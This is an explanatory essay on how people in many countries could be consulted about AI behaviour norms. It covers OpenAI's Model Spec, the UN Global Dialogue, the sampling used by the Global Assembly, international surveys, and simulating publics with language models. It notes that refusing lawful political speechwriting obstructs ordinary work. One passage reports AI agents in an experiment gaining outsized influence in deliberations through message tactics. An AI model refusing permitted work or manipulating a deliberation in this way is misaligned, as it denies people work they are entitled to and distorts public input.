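# Consulting people across countries on how AI systems should behave, without a global authority

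## Who decides how AI systems behave, and what authority is missing?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT to answer questions and write text, and the companies that build these assistants decide how they should respond. *Behaviour norms* are rules or defaults for what an AI system does in a given kind of situation, such as when it should refuse a request, add a warning, or tell the user that it is a machine. A few companies write these norms, which affect people in almost every country, and no institution has authority over all the companies and states involved. Some researchers, companies and public bodies have therefore begun to ask whether people in many countries could have a say in the norms.

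A user might ask an AI assistant for a speech that argues for one election candidate and leaves out the case for the others. The assistant could write the speech, write it with a caveat that it is one-sided, or refuse. A sensible person could defend any of these. Speechwriting is ordinary, lawful political work, and a refusal gets in the way of it. A caveat protects readers who might mistake the speech for a neutral account, although the user can easily delete it. Refusing does something to limit mass-produced persuasion, but it probably hurts a small campaign with no speechwriter more than a large one that employs several.

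No technical test can determine how AI systems should behave, and at least one developer accepts this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that its models often work in situations where there is no single moral answer everyone could agree on, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. If that is right, someone will still have to choose those trade-offs even as models become more capable.

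### How a company's norm becomes everyone's rule

To make its models behave consistently, a developer can publish the norms it wants them to follow in a *model specification*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its own a constitution. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts every instruction a model may receive into five levels of authority. Root rules have the highest authority, and nobody can switch them off in a conversation. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from the business that built a product on the model come third, and the user's instructions come fourth. Guidelines have the lowest authority, and even a hint from context can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

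Much of the document consists of *defaults*, meaning what a system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. Political persuasion shows how defaults and fixed limits fit together. Objectivity is a user-level default, so the assistant should treat politics even-handedly unless somebody explicitly asks for something different. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for a speech in favour of Candidate X and the assistant writes it. The fixed limit is a root rule that forbids the assistant from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. If a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the assistant should decline and offer a letter that doesn't target anyone.

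OpenAI also works through a harder case, in which a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the assistant to change his mind about how to vote. In the recommended reply, the assistant declines to tailor its arguments to him but gives him relevant information and the general arguments for the other candidate. OpenAI reasons that if the assistant tailored its arguments to anyone who asked, a manipulator could pose as the person he wanted to persuade.

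OpenAI allows one-sided content for broad audiences but not for targeted ones. This is a defensible choice, but not the only one. The company's separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and political messaging at scale. The assistant may therefore be allowed to write a speech even though a campaign that used it would breach OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI applies mostly the same rules everywhere. It lets local law change what the assistant answers, provided the assistant tells the user what type of content it left out and why. Apart from legal compliance, adaptations to a place or a person in OpenAI's own consumer products can override only guidelines, not higher-level rules. Voters in Kenya and Poland therefore face the same rule on targeted persuasion, whatever people in each country think about campaigning. OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests mention two groups that did not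 vote on the rule, Indian voters and young adults in Great Britain.

According to OpenAI's 2026 account, anyone at the company can comment on its specification or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from across its departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, but OpenAI decides how to use it. OpenAI has also run an exercise in which people's rankings of model answers agreed about 80% of the time with rankings derived from the specification. The gaps it found included political content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two revisions since October 2025, one in December and one in August 2026, and neither entry mentions the persuasion rule.

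Market competition is the weakest substitute for a public say when norms mainly affect third parties. OpenAI relies on competition to discipline the businesses that build on its models, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. That seems good enough for norms about tone or length, because customers who dislike them can leave. It works badly for persuasion, because a neighbour who receives a persuasive letter written with AI is not the customer and can't influence the business by leaving.

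Changing a company's written norms also does not guarantee that its models will behave differently. OpenAI usually writes its specification up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. Training lags behind the document, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. If the public persuaded a company to rewrite a norm, it would still need to check whether the model followed the new one.

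### Norms for behaviour and policy about AI

Much of the public argument about AI concerns *AI policy*, meaning what states and companies should do about the technology, rather than how AI systems should behave. Policy questions include how fast to develop AI, how governments should regulate it and who should share in the wealth it creates. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an essay from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes one such debate, which intensified in September 2026, over whether companies should slow the development of more capable systems.

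People's answers to policy questions do not show how they think an AI system should behave. Someone who wants development to slow sharply may still think that an assistant should write the speech for Candidate X, and someone who opposes all regulation may find political ghostwriting by machines repellent. A survey showing that most people in a country want stricter AI laws therefore does not help a developer decide whether the assistant should write the speech.

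Policy and norms for model behaviour overlap. A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines, for example, is a policy that sets a norm. Roughly, an answer concerns model behaviour if a model could follow or break it. A model could do so with "Refuse to write political messages aimed at one age group", but not with "Share the gains from AI fairly". Many consultations that organisers describe as giving the public a voice on AI asked only about policy, so their results may not show how people want models to behave.

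### Asking, deliberating, accepting

*Consultation* means asking people for their views while someone else keeps the power to decide. If OpenAI asked 1,000 people in ten countries how an assistant should handle the speech request, then made the decision itself, that would be a consultation, however seriously it took the replies.

*Deliberation* requires more of participants, who learn about a question and discuss it with others before they give a judgement. For example, someone who had never thought about machine-written speeches might first hear from a campaigner and an election official. A *mini-public* is a small group that organisers choose to mirror a population and bring together to deliberate. It involves fewer people so that each can give the question more time and attention.

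*Legitimacy* is what gives people good reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. For example, supporters of a losing candidate usually accept the result of a fair count. An institution can have legitimacy or power without the other. A government may enforce a rule that its citizens have no good reason to accept, and a well-run assembly may reach a conclusion that everyone has reason to respect but nobody is obliged to carry out.

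### The nearest thing to a global authority

A *global governing body* for AI would be an institution able to make and enforce rules for all states and developers. No such body exists, so nobody can settle the persuasion norm for everyone. A state can set binding rules for the companies that operate in its territory, as the European Union does with its AI Act, and a developer can set rules for its own models.

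The closest thing to a global authority is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion. It originated with an advisory group that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. According to *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the sustainable-development institute IISD, the group recommended a dialogue among governments and a scientific panel. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

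The United Nations' page for the Dialogue describes a platform where governments and other interested parties discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions. The description does not include making rules. The General Assembly could hardly have granted that power anyway, because under the UN Charter it can make recommendations to states but cannot bind them, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Companies are not UN members. A July 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limited the work to non-military AI.

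The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to supply evidence. The news site IT-Online reports that the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. A week before the Dialogue first met, the Panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments therefore arrived with shared evidence but no shared duty to act on it. A scientific panel can estimate how well machine-written persuasion works, but it cannot settle how much of it a society should tolerate.

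The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil-society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The session produced an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks, deep divides in computing power and skills persist, human rights and children need protection, and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

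Few delegations seem likely to object to any of that. The Center on International Cooperation rightly notes that the universal membership that makes the forum legitimate also pulls its conclusions towards the lowest common denominator. The UN will hold the second session in New York in May 2027, on the 3rd and 4th according to the Center. The Center's essay also says the next co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority areas.

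### Who wrote to the United Nations

Before Geneva, the co-chairs held about six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every region. How well these submissions represent world opinion depends on who sent them.

The UN invited written submissions from governments, academia, the private sector, the technical community and civil society. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, asked for approaches to AI governance that work together across borders. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for agreed "red lines", uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. Davies (2026), writing partly on behalf of a campaign for a citizens' track in the process,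 urged the UN in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to make use of the public's desire, around the world, to join the debate.

These are useful documents from people who know the subject, but in these examples they come overwhelmingly from organisations with a position to advance. IT-Online gives no count of submissions for each group, so the balance between ministries, firms, charities and private citizens is unclear. Individuals could write in, but Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* records that non-governmental participants needed accreditation to attend in Geneva and that the rules excluded anyone acting solely in a personal capacity.

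Even a large number of letters from private citizens would not have been a representative sample of the public, because the writers would have chosen themselves. Suppose that one person in ten wants assistants to refuse all one-sided political writing, and that these people care enough to be twenty times as likely as everyone else to send a submission. They would then write about 69% of the submissions, whether 1,500 people wrote or 1.5 million, so collecting more would not help. By contrast, if 1,500 people were drawn at random from a population and all of them replied, the estimate would fall within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure nineteen times in twenty.

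The results of the UN exercise need the same caution. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, a pattern that also appears in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This is good evidence that ministries and other organised interests want different things from the process, but it doesn't show what people in Indonesia or Brazil would rank first. In more than 500 submissions, participants asked for the process to continue, which is roughly what one would expect from people who chose to take part.

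The exercise was also almost entirely about policy. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and compatible systems, and human rights with oversight. A submitter could have raised the speech for Candidate X under the last theme, but no theme was specifically about it. How far the submissions shaped the outcome is a separate question. The Global Network Initiative reported that discussion groups at an event in Geneva agreed that international AI forums had not kept their promise to show how outside input affects results.

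Ordinary voters with views on how an assistant should handle that speech have therefore had no obvious place to express them, and no institution that could turn them into a rule for every developer. Can anyone ask people around the world such questions and get a fair picture of what they think? If so, does asking matter when nobody can enforce the answer?

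## Who would have to be asked, and how can they be reached?

Anyone surveying public opinion on AI behaviour first has to decide whose opinion counts. A company deciding whether its assistant should write a speech for Candidate X could ask everyone alive, everyone the decision affects, or everyone who uses the product.

The simplest population to define is everyone alive, and nobody has to argue for a place in it. In practice, organisers still leave some people out. For example, most opinion surveys cover only adults, although many teenagers use AI assistants.

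Asking everyone affected fits the common idea that people should have a say in rules that affect them, but it is hard to identify those people before the rule exists. If an AI system refuses to write a campaign speech, the refusal mostly affects small campaigns, while a finished speech also affects the voters who hear it. No register lists either group. Political persuasion affects voters almost everywhere, though, so in this case it makes little practical difference whether organisers try to consult everyone affected or every adult.

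Users are the easiest people for a company to find, because it already has a way to contact them. But asking only users, like relying on competition, gives no say to people who merely receive the persuasive letters.

### Whom each method misses

In a *probability survey*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Where no good list of residents exists, interviewers can pick small areas at random, then households within them, then one adult in each household. A probability survey is the best way to find out what a whole population thinks because it doesn't rely on volunteers, but it is slow and expensive, and interviewers may have to skip war zones and remote areas. Official lists also have gaps. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, notes that national census databases are less likely to include refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people.

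Some people a survey reaches will never have heard of AI. The polling company Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft, and people who haven't heard of it skip the questions about attitudes. Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. An abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup's final version names common uses and tools that people in each country are likely to know. Many people who had heard of AI but didn't use it gave thoughtful answers, which suggests that non-users may be worth consulting too.

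Skipping people who have never heard of AI makes sense for questions about AI in general, but less sense for questions about persuasion. They can still receive a letter that a machine wrote, and a survey could ask them about the letter without mentioning AI.

An *online panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. Organisers can question thousands of them in dozens of countries within days, and international surveys on AI such as Global Dialogues rely on online participants. Organisers often set quotas so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex, but quotas can't make up for the absence of people who are offline. Suppose a quarter of a country's adults are offline, and 60% of them want assistants to refuse one-sided political writing, compared with 30% of those online. The figure for all adults is 37.5%, but a perfect sample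 of internet users would give 30%, however large it was.

A company can also recruit participants inside its own product, as Anthropic did for its interviews with Claude users. This is cheap and can reach many people. But it leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product, including people who avoid AI because they dislike it, so the answers will probably lean towards permissive rules.

Citizens' assemblies normally choose their members by *civic lottery*, which is random selection, usually with some balancing by age, sex and region. An assembly takes far more time than a survey, so people who work long hours or look after children are more likely to decline.

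Language limits all of these methods. A team that translates its questions into the world's twenty largest languages will still miss people who speak only a smaller one, and these people often live in places that are hard to reach for other reasons.

People who can't speak freely are harder to account for, because they may take part but give a safe answer, leaving no visible gap in the results to correct. A citizen of a repressive state might tell an interviewer that assistants should refuse to write speeches against the government, whatever she really thinks. Researchers can protect her by asking only how many statements on a list she agrees with. They add the sensitive statement to the list for a random half of the sample, then compare the average number of statements each half agrees with. The difference estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement without exposing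 anyone, but it is much less precise than an estimate from a direct question.

### How the 2021 Global Assembly chose its members

In 2021 a group of civil-society organisations tried to hold a civic lottery for the whole world, to choose 100 people to discuss the climate and ecological crisis online. No register of the world's population existed, so the organisers first drew places, according to the evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. An algorithm picked 100 points on a map of the world. It was more likely to pick areas where more people live, but a cap on each location kept populous countries from getting too many points. The points fell in 49 countries. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* says that the population figures came from a NASA database and that the draw took place on 24 June, although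 the evaluation puts it in July.

The organisers then looked for a *community host* near each point, a trusted local organisation such as a library, sports club or religious group. They put out an open call, asked their professional contacts and cold-called possible partners. Each host had to find four to six potential members within 200 kilometres of its point. Under the *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, hosts had to find equal numbers of men and women, and to recruit in the street or by knocking on doors. The organisers preferred these methods because they work for people with no mobile phone or formal address. Hosts also had to look for four people who considered climate change an emergency and two who did not. The final pool held 675 people, more than the 600 that 100 hosts would have produced by finding six each.

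Finally, the organisers ran a second lottery with the open-source program Stratify Select. It drew one person for each point while matching the whole group to world figures for sex, age, education and opinion on climate change. The match was close. Fifty members were women, and 32 had never gone to school or had left before the age of 12, against a target of 32.5. People who had stayed in education until at least 20 took 21 seats, five more than their target. *Global Assembly*, by Democracy International, which hosted the German member, adds that 70 of the 100 earned ten US dollars a day or less. Online panels would struggle to find such people in similar proportions.

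Recruitment was less random than planned. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but some of the members the evaluators interviewed called their host a friend, or knew them from a language course or civil society work. Covid-19 lockdowns kept hosts from knocking on doors in many places, and some hosts were based far from their point. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city thought that recruiting in the street was too dangerous and that hosts there had to turn to people they already knew.

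Curato and her team interpret this in two ways. Recruiting through friends favours people with connections, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. But in a close-knit community everybody knows everybody, so a host could hardly find a stranger. The second interpretation is a fair defence in a village but a weaker one in a large city. Curato chaired one of the Assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluators were not complete outsiders, but they report these failures openly.

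Quotas control only the traits that organisers measure. A host's friend may have the right age and schooling and still be more sociable or more political than her neighbours. In an assembly on AI persuasion, members with ties to campaigning groups might well be more tolerant of one-sided speeches, and the quotas would still be met. The organisers may have added to the problem by requiring hosts to be proficient in English, although 64% of members needed a translator. In many countries this requirement favours hosts with more education and international contacts, who probably have friends like themselves.

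### How precise a worldwide sample can be

If a fraction *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives a certain answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when opinion splits evenly, at about 0.98/√*n*. With 1,000 respondents worldwide, that is about 3 percentage points. If 40% of them said the assistant should refuse to write the speech, the true figure would probably lie between 37% and 43%.

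Comparing countries takes many more people. If those 1,000 respondents came from 70 countries, there would be about 14 per country on average, with a margin of error of 26 points. If seven of 14 Kenyans wanted the assistant to refuse, the true share in Kenya could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The survey could estimate a world average but not show whether Kenyans and Poles disagree, unless the difference was very large. To get within 5 points in each of the 70 countries, organisers would need about 384 people per country, or nearly 27,000 in total.

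These margins cover only chance variation in who was selected. They are calculated as if everyone had an equal chance of selection and everyone selected replied, but neither is true of an online panel or of a lottery that depends on hosts' acquaintances.

Organisers often correct an unbalanced sample with *weights*, counting some people's answers more heavily because the sample contains too few people like them. This can remove some bias, but it reduces precision. The *effective sample size* is roughly the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². Suppose 500 people have a weight of 1 and 500 have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 2,000²/5,000, or 800. The 1,000 interviews are then about as precise as 800 unweighted ones, and the margin of error widens from 3.1 points to 3.5.

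Differences in population between countries can waste far more than this. Suppose that organisers interview 500 people in India and 500 in a country of 5 million, then weight the answers by population to get a joint average. The effective sample size is about 504 out of 1,000 interviews, because the smaller country's answers barely affect the result. This weighting is correct if the aim is an average across people, but the lost precision is a good reason to publish each country's answers separately.

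### Dividing seats between countries

Weighting is awkward in an assembly because each member speaks for themselves, so organisers have to balance countries when they allocate seats.

In a draw of 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, and a country of 5 million would have roughly a 6% chance of getting one. Luck matters for larger countries too. Japan and Mexico, each with more than 120 million people, got no seats in the Global Assembly. If 100 seats are drawn independently, a country of that size has about a one in five chance of getting none. In the same assembly, Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's population, got one seat, as did Ethiopia, with about twenty times as many people.

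A draw by population also doesn't account for who has the most at stake. The Bahamas, Haiti and the Pacific islands are among the territories most exposed to the climate crisis, but none of them got a seat at the assembly about it. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Even then, a country of 5 million would have slightly less than an even chance of getting a seat.

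Giving each of the UN's 193 member states one seat would guarantee that every country took part. But a resident of a country of 5 million would then be about 280 times as likely to sit in the assembly as a resident of India. That difference is hard to justify when members speak for themselves rather than for governments.

Organisers could compromise by giving every member state one seat and sharing out another 193 by population, but the resident of the small country would still have about nine times the Indian resident's chance. The WCA, a proposed world assembly with 171 seats, would instead merge small countries and split large ones to form regions of 38 to 40 million people, and recruit one person from each region. Its map is still a draft, and 171 regions of that size would hold fewer than 7 billion of the world's more than 8 billion people.

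| Rule | Total seats | India | Country of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 100 | 17.8 | 0.06 |
| One per UN member | 193 | 1 | 1 |
| Half by country, half by population | 386 | 35.3 | 1.12 |
| One per region, as in the WCA draft | 171 | about 36 | about 0.13 |

For norms that affect people as individuals, regions of equal population seem the best of these rules. They give each person a roughly equal chance of being chosen and guarantee every part of the world a seat, although small countries have to share one. Under any of the rules, it would be a mistake to treat the Indian members' view as India's view, because even a perfect random sample of 18 Indians would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

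### Can language models stand in for people nobody reached?

Organisers who can't reach people such as farmers in Chad or widows in Haiti might be tempted to simulate them with a language model, which can answer a questionnaire in seconds.

The models' own answers are a bad sign because most reflect a narrow range of the world's values. The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs since 1981. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist's article at length, describes the two scales used to compare the answers. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic security and safety to an emphasis on personal freedom. Most models landed in the same corner as the Western liberal democracies, and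 were generally even more secular and freedom-minded. Latin America, Africa and many Muslim countries fell in the more traditional half. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also favoured personal freedom but was more traditional than nearly every country.

The models also differed widely from one another, as the investor Tunguz points out in a summary of the chart, so the simulated public's answers would depend on which model an organiser chose. Earlier research found a similar Western lean. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes two studies with tens of thousands of participants from dozens of countries, in which OpenAI's GPT models answered more like people in the West than like people elsewhere.

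The Economist's comparison measured what models answer by default, not how well they can imitate a particular person, so it doesn't settle the matter. A model might do better if someone gave it a detailed description of the farmer or asked the questions in her language. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to four models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers depended more on the language than on the model.

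But asking a model questions in another language doesn't necessarily bring its answers closer to what speakers of that language think. The Economist also describes a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models politically charged questions in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more pro-government the answers in its language were, compared with the answers in English. Waight's team attributes this to state-controlled media in the training data. If a model were used to simulate citizens of a repressive state because the real ones could not speak freely, its answers would therefore tend to repeat the official line.

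It is also very hard to check a simulation of people whom nobody has reached. Organisers can compare simulated answers with real ones for groups they have surveyed. But a model that predicts the views of city dwellers with internet access may still be wrong about nomads, and organisers would have no answers from nomads to reveal the error.

A more promising idea is to have a model interview a real person and then speak for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 Americans from an online panel. Each participant took part in three exercises, each of which divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as data consent and limits on government surveillance. These topics concern AI policy rather than how a model should behave. In one exercise, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then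 argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In another, the participants joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget using their answers and four simulated interviews.

Participants rated direct discussion highest, at 7.6 on a ten-point scale, followed by representation by an agent at 6.9 and the single model at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% seems to come from one satisfaction questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

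Direct discussion in this experiment meant talking to machines, so the results don't show how agents compare with an ordinary citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

The team also ran discussions in which agents represented invented people, and the results give little support to fully simulated consultations. In all 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the groups agreed by the earliest round at which a discussion could end. Real people would be unlikely to agree that quickly about machine-written political speeches. The researchers switched to discussions about dividing budgets, partly so that some disagreement would last.

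The researchers varied the agents' instructions in 5,947 of the budget discussions with invented people. Agents had more influence on the result when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. In a real consultation, participants who knew these tricks could gain more than their fair share of influence, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

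Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, which seems right. An agent can't represent someone whom nobody has interviewed, but it could make taking part less demanding. Members of the Global Assembly spent 68 hours on it over 11 weeks. A farmer who could never spare that much time might manage a short interview, if someone finds her and the model works well in her language.

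## What do international surveys and interviews reveal about the norms people want?

Most questions in the large international studies of opinion on AI are about how people feel about the technology, how much they use it and what they expect it to do to their lives. A developer deciding whether its assistant should write the speech for Candidate X needs to know what people think the assistant should do, and two people who are equally worried about AI may disagree about that.

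### Surveys of feelings and expectations

In a standard survey, researchers ask everyone the same questions, usually with a fixed list of answers, and publish the share of people who chose each one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned such a survey from the polling company GeoPoll between November 2024 and January 2025. The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covers 21 countries and 36 languages, with about 1,000 respondents per country. Unusually, UNDP included 15- to 17-year-olds, who made up 6% of respondents.

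UNDP describes the survey as representing 63% of the world's population, which is roughly the share living in the 21 countries surveyed. But it surveyed 1,002 people in Comoros, which has fewer than a million inhabitants, and 1,030 in India, so the pooled answers don't necessarily mirror the views of that 63%. The results for single countries are therefore more useful than a simple average of all respondents.

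The best-known results concern trust. According to The Star's *Study* (2025), a news report on the survey, more than six in ten people in developing countries trusted AI systems to serve society's best interests, and 83% of respondents in China said they trusted AI. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) adds that people in the highest-income countries may trust AI less, although people in richer countries use it more.

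Any gap in trust between China and Germany or the United States may come partly from how UNDP ran its survey. It interviewed people by telephone in 19 countries, including China, but used a web questionnaire in Germany and the United States. People tend to give more agreeable answers to a live interviewer than to a form, and a Chinese respondent might also hesitate to criticise a national priority to a stranger on the phone. It would be fairer to compare China with Australia and Japan, rich countries that UNDP also surveyed by telephone.

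UNDP also asked people what they expected from AI. In countries that score low or medium on its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, 70% expected AI to make them more productive, according to UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025). People in the highest-scoring countries were more likely to expect a loss of personal control. UNDP's *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which answers questions from an online audience, suggests this is because they have seen more automation and heard more about surveillance, but says the explanation needs more research. It also says the survey covered only perceptions, expectations and experiences.

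A developer can't derive a norm from any of this. One person may trust an assistant because it seems neutral, and another because it does what he asks. Both would say they trust AI, but the first might want it to refuse to write the speech, while the second would want it written. High trust could even justify a stricter rule, since a machine may more easily persuade people who trust it.

The polling company Ipsos has tracked attitudes to AI for five years. Its latest survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), covers 32 countries and reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos and other surveys, similarly finds that majorities in most countries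 think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that nervousness is growing.

Gallup found the same mixture while testing questions for its 2026 World Poll. Its draft asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and the people in its test interviews objected to choosing. A woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others were calm about their own prospects but worried for young people starting work. As Lau and Nugroho explain, the final questionnaire has a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling. The answers should describe people's feelings more accurately, but a developer could not turn them into a rule for the speech either.

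### The same question in different countries

Comparing countries requires people to understand a question in the same way everywhere, which is difficult when the question is about "AI". In Gallup's test interviews, people mostly took the word to mean chatbots, not search tools or smart home devices, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the name for all of it. Gallup's definition therefore names common uses and locally familiar tools. This makes the question easier to understand, but if the examples are chatbots in one country and photo editors in another, a difference in worry between the two may partly reflect the examples. Gallup plans to check whether its definition produces comparable answers as the results come in.

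Uneven awareness can also distort comparisons, because Gallup skips the attitude questions for people who have never heard of AI. Suppose half the adults in a country have heard of it, and 60% of them are worried. Two years later 80% have heard of it, but only 30% of the newcomers are worried. The published figure would fall from 60% to about 49%, even though nobody in the original group had changed their mind. Publishing the worried share of all adults alongside the worried share of those who have heard of AI would make this visible.

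Translation adds further problems. At the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, some members of an expert group on statistics warned that technical terms could confuse people in multilingual surveys or where literacy is low. The group agreed to keep such terms out of the questions themselves. Ordinary words can also cause problems. In Spanish, *propaganda electoral* is a neutral term for campaign material, while "electoral propaganda" sounds sinister in English. If a survey used these phrases in Mexico and Britain, Mexicans might seem more relaxed about machine-written persuasion than Britons simply because the British question sounded worse.

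Even background questions need more than translation. The English questionnaire published as UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* lists education levels such as "Certificate I, II, III/IV" and "Year 8, 9, 10, 11, 12", which are Australian categories. Interviewers in Kyrgyzstan presumably had a local version, so someone had to match Kyrgyz qualifications to Australian ones before graduates from the two countries could be compared.

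Researchers can test whether people use a word in the same way by asking everyone to rate the same short example, called an *anchoring vignette*. For instance, before asking whether an assistant should refuse manipulative requests, an interviewer could read everyone the same letter and ask how manipulative it is. If Poles rate the letter 8 out of 10 on average and Kenyans rate it 5, the two groups probably have different standards for calling something manipulative, and researchers can adjust for that. The technique works only if people in both countries understand the letter in the same way.

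### Global Dialogues and the answers people write themselves

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that seeks public input on technology, runs a series of online consultations called Global Dialogues. It held seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. An eighth round had 1,041 participants in 64 countries.

Participants answer a set of questions on a topical subject, in their own words if they like, and judge answers that other participants have written. The result is a collection of statements with an estimate of how many people agree with each. Participants can suggest options that the organisers didn't think of, which a fixed list of answers doesn't allow. For example, an organiser who asked about the speech for Candidate X might expect the answers "write it", "add a caveat" and "refuse". A participant could suggest instead that the assistant should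 write the speech but offer to write one for the other side too, and the others could say whether they agreed.

The estimates are less certain than they look, because no participant can read a thousand answers. If 1,000 people each judged ten of 1,000 answers, a typical answer would receive only ten judgements, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Software can improve the estimates by predicting people's missing votes from those of similar participants, but many of the "votes" are then predictions.

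The Collective Intelligence Project calls the interface deliberative. Participants see other people's views, which most surveys don't allow, but they learn and discuss much less by judging a series of statements than they would in a citizens' assembly.

Most of the published findings are about attitudes. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of the 2025 rounds, reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. About 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. And 44.5% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, compared with 4.8% who felt less certain. This last result matters for political persuasion because an assistant that confirms what people already think could harden their opinions even if nobody asks it for persuasive writing. But self-reports are weak evidence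 that AI caused the change.

A few findings come close to norms. While 54% of people found AI companions acceptable for the lonely, only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable. But someone can disapprove of such a relationship and still think a company shouldn't prevent adults from having one, so this finding doesn't establish that a developer's assistant should refuse to play a romantic partner.

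The clearest case is children's attachment to AI, which 73.1% of respondents supported actively discouraging. An assistant could follow that norm, perhaps by reminding a child that it is a machine or by declining to act as a best friend. But these are different rules, and parents or schools could do the discouraging instead. Also asking who should act, and how, would have made the result something a developer could use.

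### Is the sample representative of the globe?

The Collective Intelligence Project says it surveys a representative sample of the world's population. But participants join online, so the sample excludes people without internet access, and the results suggest that it also includes unusually keen AI users. Two-thirds of participants use AI for emotional support at least once a month, and three-quarters of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly.

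UNDP's telephone interviews suggest much lower AI use. Tech Brew reports that only 14.4% of people in countries with low or medium development had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, and about 23.6% in countries with high development, such as China. The surveys asked different questions, and AI use grew during 2025, but it is hard to believe that two-thirds of the world's people were turning to AI for emotional support within a year of these interviews.

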